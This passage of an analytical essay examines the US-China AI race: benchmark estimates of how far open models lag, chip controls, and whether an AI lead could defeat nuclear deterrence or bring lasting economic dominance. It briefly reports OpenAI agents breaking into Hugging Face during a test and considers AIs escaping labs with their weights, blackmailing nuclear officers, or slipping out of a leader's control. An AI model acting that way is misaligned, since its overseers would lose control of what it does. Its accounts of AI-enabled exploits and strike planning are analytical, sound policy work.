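A follower can also rediscover what the leader found, which is much easier once it knows that the discovery is possible. Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile, which several runners managed soon after Roger Bannister first did in 1954. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI published few details, but several other developers had reasoning models within months. DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months after o1 and trained it with perhaps a tenth of the computation, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

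The same thing has happened outside chatbots. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins. A small group of academics working from limited public information came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release.

Published papers and researchers who change jobs also make catching up easier, but they help the leader too. Chinese companies publish much of their research, and American companies read it. Some techniques save more computing power in large training runs than in small ones, so a leader with more chips can gain more from the same paper.

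The leader probably gains more than it loses when researchers move. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, while those at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000. The American salaries are around twice as high even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

Even a follower that understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release would have to train its own version, which might take three months. Distillation is also delayed, because the follower can't collect the model's answers until the model is available and then has to train on them. Followers that copy would therefore lag by at least the time it takes to train, and during very fast progress they would fall further behind in capability unless they could also shorten their training runs.

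### How far behind followers are

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The average difference in score was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

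"Not clearly better" is a generous standard. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times using random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the gap grew to six months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the best American model. To measure the gap, CAISI estimates a capability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each task, so that a model's odds of solving a task are *e* to the power of *θ* − *δ*. It then checks when the best American model had the same capability as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

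CAISI's results also show how large an eight-month lag is. On its scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within a day of DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

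Followers seem to be closer in hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, the Z.ai model that Hugging Face used, with older closed models. On 70 tasks that each tested a specific skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier.

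AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack on a simulated network without help. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled, and overall got about as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

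AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) supports the warning, since it found the model about four months behind in hacking but six overall. AISI also doesn't claim that open models will match the jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, so the results don't show how open or closed models would fare against a well-protected target.

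The latest figures are at the longer end of AISI's range. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was six to seven months behind in hacking. In September, it had found that open models were about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Epoch and AISI use different hacking tests, so the October figure doesn't prove that the gap has grown since July.

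A model that is half a year behind can still do serious damage. Epoch gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

### Why the estimates disagree

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that a lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed. On one ranking, Kimi K3 had finished ahead of Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until June. scaling01 measured the same model's lag in several ways:

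| Method | Lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, compared with the nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, compared using long-term trends | 2.9 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with the nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, compared using long-term trends | 6.1 months |
| Time for Chinese models to match Mythos Preview, counted from its April release | 11 months (a forecast) |

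The shortest estimates of the lag depend most on the choice of index. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, gives more than half the weight in its index to short coding problems and to tasks that agents carry out with software tools. Chinese companies do well at both. Epoch's index covers a wider range of tests and adjusts for their difficulty. On some of these, such as the research-level mathematics in FrontierMath, Kimi K3 was still behind an American model that was seven months old. However, Kimi K3's score on Epoch's index was preliminary, and scaling01 had to estimate the score for Mythos Preview.

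The 11-month figure measures a different lag from the others. The usual, backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The two would be equal if both sides moved at the same steady pace. If the leader has just made a large jump, the backward-looking lag misses it, because the follower hasn't reached that level yet. A state worried about what the leader can do today needs the forward-looking lag, which nobody can measure until the follower has caught up.

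The lag also depends on when someone measures it. It grows by a day every day until the follower releases a new model, then suddenly shrinks, so estimates made the week of a release will be the lowest. Lambert observes that a new open model comes out every four to six months and sets off another round of claims that the gap has never been smaller.

Developers can also choose tests that make their models look good. V4 Pro matched two-month-old American models in DeepSeek's own results, but only eight-month-old ones in CAISI's tests. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's technical paper, which gives a longer lag than those results showed, "approximately 3 to 6 months". Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but on CAISI's unpublished programming test it scored 42 percent, while Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent and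 Mythos Preview 80 percent.

*How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks to measure the time from when a closed model first passes a given score to when an open model does. Open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks that anyone can download, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. A likely reason is that developers of open models train on the public questions, or on very similar ones.

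Another possible reason is that many public tests have become too easy to separate the best models. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 both scored about 91 percent on a public set of science questions, which may just mean that neither had much room to do better. The comparison can also make open models look further behind than they are. People who run private tests often rent open models from outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower the score. OpenAI has had access to some of the FrontierMath questions, which may have helped closed models pass the thresholds early.

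So the lag in general capability is probably more than four months and could be as long as ten. The gap in practical work may be larger than even private tests suggest, because the leading American companies have more customers and learn from how those customers use their models. But followers' models are now good at more than tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

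### What chip controls do

Chinese companies have built models close to the frontier even though the United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a tenth of the computation used for GPT-5, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored two points lower on Epoch's index, well within the margin of error.

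The controls matter more once the follower has a model. A developer trains a model once, but each copy needs chips for as long as it runs. If China had a model as good as America's that needed the same computing power per copy, but had only a sixteenth of America's total computing power, it could run a sixteenth as many copies. That might not matter for drafting a ministry's documents, but it would matter a great deal for attacking thousands of networks at once or giving every weapons engineer a team of AI assistants. As scaling01 points out, the number and speed of a country's chips would matter in a war, in addition to the quality of its best model.

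Chinese models may partly make up for this by being cheaper to run. AISI found that tasks DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.5 could both solve every time cost $0.28 each with DeepSeek's model and $12.50 with Anthropic's. But prices include the seller's profit, and a company may sell at a loss to win customers, so a model that is 45 times cheaper doesn't necessarily need 45 times fewer chips.

Chip controls also slow the development of new models somewhat, because experiments need so much computing power. *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites this need as a reason to doubt that followers can catch up by copying alone. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on training the models they release, which they wouldn't need to do if they could simply copy American methods.

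A shortage of chips would hurt more if the best models became much larger. scaling01 reports a rumour that Mythos has 10 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as Kimi K3. American companies are also building data centres with millions of chips. Tang Jie, who runs Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

China can get around the controls by smuggling chips, renting them in other countries, or making its own. According to Epoch's essay, the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but the outlook after that is much less certain.

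### If the leader stops sharing

Most of these ways of catching up depend on the leader selling its best models to the public, but it could keep them to itself. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. Published lags are measured from the release date, so they omit those weeks. In July, scaling01 suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI already had stronger models and were not releasing them, partly because of legal uncertainty.

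Keeping a model private would do most to prevent distillation, since outsiders couldn't collect its answers. They could still train on older models, but the results would reflect what the leader had been able to do months before. It would do less to prevent rediscovery if the leader announced what the model could do, because that would tell followers what to aim for. Complete secrecy would remove that clue too, but the leader would then have no customers to help pay for its chips. (It would also leave other states without access to the best AI.)

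Secrecy is hard while thousands of people work at the leading companies, because they talk to friends, change jobs, and sometimes spy. Kokotajlo had argued that research would speed up much more than spying. In a later exchange about Tom Davidson's essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, he added that once AI does all the research, nobody at the company needs to know the important secrets. There would be no employees for a rival to hire or recruit as spies, and he thinks it would be fairly easy to stop the AIs from leaking. The leader's better AI would also make its computers harder to hack.

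This argument is partly convincing, since a company with no human researchers has none who could leak its secrets or take them to a rival. But the argument assumes that the company controls its AIs, and OpenAI did not control its agents when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. An AI that can escape a laboratory could take secrets or its own weights with it.

The reply to Kokotajlo in that exchange was that spies and hackers probably account for only a small share of the spread of technology, and that selling and publishing products matters more. Followers would also have AI of their own, and copying should be easier than inventing because a finished product offers clues. If AI makes invention 100 times faster, it should speed up copying by at least as much.

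Kokotajlo answered that this works only if both sides have equally good AI. A follower whose AI was six months behind might copy several times faster while the leader worked 100 times faster, so a product would be obsolete by the time the follower had copied it. At today's pace, a follower six months behind still has AI good enough to really help it catch up. If the leader's research suddenly became much faster, the same lag could leave the follower with AI that was little help, until progress slowed again and it could close the gap.

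## Whether an AI lead could defeat a nuclear-armed rival

A runner-up that fell years behind in AI would still have its nuclear weapons. The leader could dictate terms to it only if better AI removed the threat of nuclear retaliation.

Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks an AI lead would be enough to defeat a nuclear-armed rival. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he claims that whoever leads in superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, and he compares it to the Gulf War of 1991. According to *AGI as National Security*, a summary of his argument, the two sides in that war had similar numbers, but one had technology 20 to 30 years ahead and dominated completely. Superintelligence could squeeze a century of military progress into a few years, so even a short lead might create a larger technology gap than the one in 1991.

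Like Kokotajlo's argument from steamships, the comparison with Iraq holds only if technology advances enormously faster than it used to, so that a lead of a few months equals decades at the old pace. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, though Aschenbrenner suggests that the leader might neutralise a rival's nuclear forces too, with advanced sensors and swarms of drones.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out the conditions for the first state with ASI to gain a decisive military advantage, meaning that it could defeat any rival, even a nuclear power. ASI would have to bring a very fast leap in military capability, because if the gains came gradually, other states would build their own ASI and keep up, or interfere while they still could. Above all, ASI would have to stop a nuclear power from credibly threatening to retaliate. Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument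 that ASI would meet these conditions, to show that anyone who believes it should fear the race.

The political scientist James Fearon thinks even superintelligence is unlikely to let a state safely attack a well-prepared nuclear power. He makes this argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

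A nuclear power relies for protection on its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment wrote about AI's effect on this capability in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and discussed the article with 80,000 Hours. To defeat it, an attacker could try to destroy every weapon before launch, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down whatever the rival launches. It could also combine these methods so that each makes up for the others' failures.

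### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile silos don't move, so an attacker knows where they are, though it needs an almost direct hit to destroy each one. Submarines are much harder to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for them across tens of millions of square miles of ocean, which shipping makes noisier every year. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other underwater.

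AI could help find submarines by combining signals that are too faint to reveal much alone, such as a distant sound, the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull, and the slight surface wake of a moving submarine. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also expects AI to make the necessary hardware affordable. He imagines a large fleet of radar satellites looking for wakes day and night, and laser satellites that could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, though only in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine.

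Winter-Levy doubts that the drones would find the submarines, because most have little endurance and can't communicate far without revealing their position. An attacker that wanted to watch the whole ocean would also have to put sensors in waters where the rival could sabotage them. The rival could also create false targets by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon relays a suggestion that states could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy navies, though satellites could still search a lake. Tom Stefanick, who has studied these measures and countermeasures, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

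The Cold War suggests that a state can leave part of its nuclear deterrent exposed for years. From the 1960s to the 1980s the American navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but the United States never tracked the submarines well enough to disarm it.

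Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which hide in tunnels and under bridges and move at night or under cloud. AI looks well suited to finding them. It could search the satellite images and intercepted signals that the United States collects, which probably exceed what its analysts can study, and it could learn to recognise Chinese launchers from pictures of parades in Beijing. An approximate location would be enough, because in most published models the attacker covers the area where a launcher might be with nuclear warheads. Narrowing that area reduces the number of warheads needed.

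Radar satellites work in darkness and through cloud, so they would take away some of the launchers' usual cover. But even without good AI, the owner could still put netting over the roads, build decoys, drive the trucks faster or, in a crisis, shoot down the satellites.

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, goes further in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). He argues that combining the sensor data for a disarming strike may be beyond any possible computer, because some problems become unmanageable as the number of uncertain objects grows. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. A problem that no computer can solve perfectly may still have solutions that work most of the time, but that isn't enough for a disarming strike, since one surviving submarine could destroy many cities. Geist also expects AI to be good at deception. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military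 Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his view that AI might act as a "fog of war machine", hiding weapons at least as well as it finds them.

### Silencing the command system

An attacker that stopped launch orders from reaching the submarines might not have to find them all at once. The American network for detecting an attack and passing on orders has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. AI might help an attacker track mobile command posts, but it would help little against bunkers 700 metres underground, which can survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

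Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible route and the hardest to assess. AI could find unknown flaws in warning systems or block the transmission of orders. But the attacker would probably have to stay inside the rival's network until it was ready to strike, and if the rival noticed, it might conclude that an attack was coming. The attacker would also have to test its malware on a model of the network, which would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system. The rival can also disconnect its most important computers from outside networks and use AI to look for flaws in its own defences.

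Even a successful attack might only delay retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which they open if they judge that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The letter may tell them to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if the leadership was dead. An attacker would therefore have to stop people and machines that could retaliate without further orders from the leadership.

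Pimpale thinks the attacker could shorten the rival's warning time instead. A submarine close to its target could fire missiles on a low, flat path that cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, while AI-assisted hacking confused the rival's sensors. That would help against missiles in silos, which the rival might otherwise fire before the attacker's warheads landed, but not against undetected submarines.

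### Intercepting what is launched

A missile from Russia or China takes less than 30 minutes to reach the United States and travels at about 20 times the speed of sound. American defences could probably stop a single missile, but their success rate would fall sharply against a large attack. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but certainly not Russia's.

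AI could predict a missile's path faster, help design lighter interceptors, and learn to tell warheads from decoys. Telling them apart requires reliable data about the rival's decoys, but the rival can corrupt that data by behaving misleadingly in tests it knows others are watching. Pimpale proposes keeping tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, much like Brilliant Pebbles, an American plan from the 1980s that proved too expensive.

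Fearon lists ways around even a perfect missile shield. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean underwater. A rival could also smuggle small bombs into the leader's cities in advance, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields. The leader would have to block every such route, including those its rival hadn't thought of yet.

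### How good the attacker would have to be

Suppose the rival has 200 warheads ready for retaliation, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, whether by destroying it before launch, blocking the order to fire it or intercepting it. On average, two would get through. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none does is 0.99 to the 200th power, or about 13 percent.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Average number that arrive | Chance that none arrives |
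|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 20 | less than one in a billion |
| 99 percent | 2 | 13 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 0.2 | 82 percent |
| 99.95 percent | 0.1 | 90 percent |

To have a 90 percent chance that no warhead arrives, the attacker has to stop each one with a probability of about 99.95 percent, a failure rate of roughly one in 2,000. This is more plausible if the attacker has several layers of defence. If it destroys 95 percent of the warheads before launch and intercepts 99 percent of the rest, only 0.05 percent get through.

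The attacker would also have to know that its system was this good. To be 95 percent confident that an interceptor fails less than once in 2,000 attempts, the attacker would need about 6,000 realistic tests in a row without a failure. It could perhaps run that many tests on one component, but it can't rehearse a surprise attack on every submarine, truck and silo at once. This is Fearon's main objection. AI can run better simulations, but nobody could tell whether their predictions were accurate, because there would be no real attacks to compare them with.

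The attacker's odds improve greatly if the warheads share a weakness. Suppose the attacker has a 50 percent chance of disabling the entire command system, which would prevent any launch. If that fails, it has a 99 percent chance of stopping each warhead, as before. The chance that none arrives is then 50 percent plus half of the 13 percent chance of stopping them all, or about 57 percent. If the chance of disabling the command system were 88 percent, the total would reach about 90 percent without any improvement in the interceptors.

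Submarines are a shared weakness too, because sinking one can destroy as many as 200 warheads. If the whole force in the example were on one submarine, an attacker with a 99 percent chance of sinking it in time would have the same chance of stopping every warhead. If the force were spread across ten submarines, with the same odds for each, that chance would fall to about 90 percent. A rival therefore gets much more protection from spreading warheads among many vessels, trucks and silos, with different ways of receiving orders, than from adding warheads to the ones it has.

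A failure shared by many interceptors can also ruin the attacker. If a decoy fools one interceptor, it will probably fool thousands with the same software. If there is a 10 percent chance that the interceptors have a flaw that would let something through, the chance of a perfect result can't be higher than 90 percent, however well they did in tests. Such a flaw could also let many warheads through at once. Suppose the attacker has a 99 percent chance of stopping all 200 warheads and a 1 percent chance of stopping none. An average of two would get through, as in the first example, but the attacker would have a 1 percent chance of being hit by all 200.

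People disagree about whether the attacker has to stop every weapon. Most academics who study deterrence think an attack that left 10 percent of Russian or Chinese weapons intact would still be a disaster for the United States. But American policy has long been to target a rival's nuclear forces, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If the leader's government shares that view, a fairly effective strike might give it some leverage over the runner-up. Most governments would still give up a great deal to avoid losing even two cities, so the leverage would be greatest when the leader cared much more than the runner-up about the issue in dispute.

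### Building the means in time

Pimpale argues that many of these difficulties are matters of cost. If a rival's missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender can't keep up. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stayed the same, the rival couldn't keep up. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build, mostly by doing the intellectual work and without needing better robots.

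But a tenfold reduction would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile, and his example requires a hundredfold reduction. Even a tenfold reduction looks difficult, judging by the accounts he cites from two American rocket companies. Research takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales take 21 or 22 percent. If AI did all of that for free, costs would fall by 49 to 69 percent. For a tenfold reduction, the rest, which includes parts, factory work and launches, would also have to become three to five times cheaper. Some of it might, since the price of parts also includes research. For example, the instrument that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, though its physical components may cost only a few thousand.

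Pimpale also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. If the rival were six months behind, it would get the same savings six months later, probably long before anyone had tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. It could spend the savings on decoys, which are much cheaper than interceptors. So a lag like the present one would give the leader little advantage in building hardware unless AI also made construction very fast, but a lag of several years could be dangerous.

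Winter-Levy points out that other states might barely notice a sudden improvement in how well AI analyses existing intelligence, but they would see new satellites going up and sensors going into the ocean. The leader might therefore secretly gain the ability to track missile-carrying trucks. But finding every submarine and building a missile shield would probably take new equipment, and the rival could respond while the leader was building it. Even if the breakthrough happens overnight, armed forces need time to test new technology and change their plans.

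Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion by asking how large a lead would have to be. They imagine AI progress as numbered levels. A decisive advantage might appear only when the leader is at level 30 and its rival at level 15, whereas people who expect such an advantage seem to think that, at some level, being one level ahead will be enough to defeat anyone. Military strength still depends heavily on having many weapons, and slow progress in robotics makes it doubtful that a leader could manufacture them quickly.

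A lead that large would also be hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect rival states to steal the leader's model weights, because AI companies are nowhere near secure enough to stop a well-resourced government. If rivals can't steal the weights, they expect them to sabotage the leader's project. They accept that rapidly self-improving AI could still create a huge lead, but they think this would make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no state would have a decisive advantage. The runner-up would still be at risk, because an AI that escaped the leader's control could threaten other countries as well.

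*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a rival able to spy on the leader's project can copy what it finds and keep up, while a rival that can't may use force to stop the project. According to the paper, the leader could avoid serious danger of war only if its rivals didn't understand what ASI would mean, didn't know how close the leader was, or thought they might win themselves. If rivals didn't understand ASI, there would be no reason to race. They are unlikely to miss how close the leader is, because a huge project uses visible amounts of electricity and equipment. If they thought they might win, the leader's margin would be thin.

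Fearon's case also has a gap, because he admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders or the officers who control its nuclear weapons. He replies that policy can't be discussed sensibly if people may imagine any power that physics allows, and that no government could safely be trusted with such a machine. This explains why he sets the possibility aside, but it doesn't make it less likely.

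### What doubt about the advantage does to the race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use their doubts to challenge the argument for racing. By their account, advocates think that each state gets roughly 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A state then does better by racing whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races.

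They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of its dangers, including nuclear war and loss of control. Then they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because it may not bring a decisive advantage. A state whose rival holds back now gets 3 whether or not it races, so it has no reason to race. But if its rival races, it still does better by racing, which gets it 1 rather than 0.

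If the last reduction had lowered the value of racing alone by only half a point, to 3.5, racing would still have been the better choice whatever the rival did. They say that only the order of the numbers should count, but a modest change in the estimated likelihood of a decisive advantage would be enough to change that order. They also decline to say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race.

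Katzke and Futerman also argue for restraint, but they assume the advantage is real. ASI that could overpower foreign armies would be catastrophic if it escaped control. If it stayed under control, the few people who commanded it could also overpower their own country's institutions, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect. They conclude that each state would prefer that nobody built ASI and would race only if it expected the other to. However, a government that thinks it can control ASI and worries mostly about foreign domination may weigh these dangers differently.

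Other contributors to the RAND and Perry World House collection worry about what governments believe. Karl Mueller argues that even if a disarming strike is unrealistic, a state might attack first because it fears a rival is close to managing one. Miles Brundage agrees, and also thinks the speed of the race is itself dangerous. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period when nobody knows what rivals' AI can do. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer, because states would reach a shared understanding of the risks sooner. But a fast race also leaves less time to hide more missiles or fix a weak command system, and a government that believes its secrets are keeping it ahead would find it hard to be open.

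Falling behind in AI may still hurt a state that keeps its nuclear deterrent. Such a state might build more warheads, put its forces on higher alert, or let junior commanders launch without orders from the capital. These steps make a disarming strike harder, but they cost money, and the last two make an accidental war more likely.

### Whether the leader would use its lead

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern asks what the United States would do if it got AGI a year or two before China. China would see that AGI was possible and start a crash programme. The United States could try to stop that programme with hacking or air strikes, share the technology, or enjoy a year of rapid growth until China caught up. Gwern argues that winning gains the leader very little if it isn't willing to stop its rival from catching up. He doesn't accept the reply that AGI would think of a plan, since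 the plans that would work may be the ones the government has already refused to carry out.

The United States was in a similar position from 1945 until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon and ended the American monopoly. The mathematician John von Neumann had wanted to bomb Moscow before that happened. Gwern thinks this was a workable way to preserve the monopoly but was never going to happen. Winter-Levy says American leaders didn't think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and didn't want to start another war or look like the aggressor.

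The United States had no nuclear retaliation to fear in those years, so a modern leader would have even more reason to hesitate. Lalwani imagines an official telling the president that an AI has located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would have to trust that claim enough to fire hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons.

Pimpale expects better aim to weaken this restraint. Cold War planners used huge warheads because their missiles were inaccurate, and the fallout would have killed millions. If missiles landed within a few metres of their targets, much smaller warheads would be enough, and he estimates that the attack might kill tens of thousands, about as many as have died in wars that governments were willing to start. But the attacker would have to know exactly where each weapon is. If it had to cover whole regions with warheads to hit the trucks, the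 death toll would rise again.

He also thinks a leader could benefit from the ability without using it, by credibly threatening to win almost any war. The threat would work only if the runner-up believed in an untested capability. Still, one state's restraint in the 1940s gives a runner-up today little assurance. The next leader might have a different government or be more afraid of waiting.

### What nuclear weapons don't protect

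Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to wrestling, in which the bigger and more skilful side usually wins. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power, but they have failed to make it give up its nuclear weapons. Likewise, a huge economic lead from AI would not guarantee that a state could force a nuclear-armed rival to give in.

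The auction also implies that a government can credibly risk nuclear war to prevent an invasion or its own overthrow, but not over a trade rule, a disputed reef or the bank accounts in Noahpinion's scenario. On these lesser issues, a state with better AI could push a nuclear-armed rival much harder. It might also win a limited war. Fearon gives the example of China using AI to find and destroy American forces near Taiwan at the start of an attack. The United States would still have its nuclear weapons, but it would have to decide whether Taiwan was worth the risk of using them.

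The leader would not always get its way below that level either. Winter-Levy describes the record of sanctions, hacking and propaganda against nuclear powers as extremely mixed at best. Those attempts all predate superintelligence, though, and he accepts that AI could produce new kinds of pressure that bypass nuclear weapons.

States without nuclear weapons have much less protection. The Gulf War comparison applies to them almost directly, because an attacker needs only to win on the battlefield. Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan, an early adopter, to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He guesses that AI will favour defenders once several states have it, since attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors and weapons make them easier to find and hit. A country would benefit from this only if it had the technology before the attack. Open-weight models might provide some of the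 software, but the country would still have to buy or build the drones, or rely on a nuclear-armed ally that was willing to risk its own cities.

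## Whether a lead could become permanent economic dominance

A nuclear-armed follower might be safe from invasion and still fall so far behind economically that it could no longer compete with the leader in anything. Past technological leads didn't last long enough for this to happen. Other countries copied Britain's machines and America's semiconductors, invested in their own, and caught up. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report, examines what would have to be true for an AI lead to last long enough.

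Sytsma says a leader has a decisive economic advantage when AI capability, AI use and investment reinforce one another so strongly that its economic lead keeps widening until the follower can't restore the balance in time to matter. The direction of change matters more than the size of the lead, so a leader that is only 10 percent richer might have this advantage even though one that is twice as rich but losing ground would not. He doesn't claim that such a leader could make the follower obey, because that would also depend on institutions, deterrence and what the leader chose to do.

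### How the gaps feed one another

Sytsma imagines two economies, which could be countries or blocs of allies, and follows the gaps between them:

- The technology gap, *x*, compares how productive each economy's technology makes a unit of labour.
- The deployment gap, *z*, compares how much labour each economy has per person, counting AI workers as well as human ones.
- The hardware gap, *h*, compares their capacity to run AI, including chips, data centres and electricity.
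- The income gap, *y*, compares their output per person.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. If investment keeps pace with productivity, *y* = *x* + *z*, so a leader with technology twice as good and twice as much labour per person has four times the income. If investment is slow, *y* starts at 70 percent of *x* + *z* and rises as the leader builds up capital.

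The leader begins with a temporary head start. Once that has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

- change in *x* = λ₁*x* + β × (the smaller of *z* and *h*)
- change in *z* = λ₂*z* + ρ*x* − τ × (any excess of *z* over *h*)
- change in *h* = λ₃*h* + μ*y*

Each λ is the effect of a gap on its own growth. A negative λ means the gap tends to close, for example because the follower copies the leader's technology. If λ₁ were −0.14 and nothing else affected the technology gap, it would halve in about five years. A positive λ₁ means a bigger technology gap grows faster, as it might if the leader's better AI sped up its research. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion.

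The other parameters describe how the gaps affect one another. Using AI widely teaches the leader how to improve its technology (β). Better technology then encourages wider use (ρ). Extra income pays for extra hardware (μ), while a shortage of hardware limits deployment (τ).

A positive λ₁ has large effects because *x* is a logarithm, so doubling *x* squares the ratio of the leader's technology to the follower's. A leader with technology twice as good as the follower's would later have technology 4 times as good, then 16 times, then 256 times. With λ₁ at 0.5, the highest value Sytsma considers, each step takes about 17 months even without any contribution from the other gaps.

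### Falling behind without self-improving AI

The gap can also widen when λ₁ is negative, which means that technology spreads to the follower and the leader's AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. Suppose that both economies have all the hardware they need. The leader uses more AI, learns from the experience, builds better AI and so finds more uses for it. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel, and it makes the gap widen if

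βρ > λ₁λ₂

The left side is the strength of the loop, and the right side is the strength of the forces that close the technology and deployment gaps. In one of his illustrations, β and ρ are both 0.9 and both λs are −0.2. Copying alone would halve the technology gap every three and a half years, but the loop is about twenty times stronger than the forces closing the gaps (0.81 against 0.04), so the follower still falls further behind.

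If hardware is scarce, the leader can't use more AI until it has more chips and data centres. Its higher income lets it buy them faster than the follower can. Using them teaches it to make better AI, which raises its income again. This reinvestment loop makes the gap widen if

βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ)

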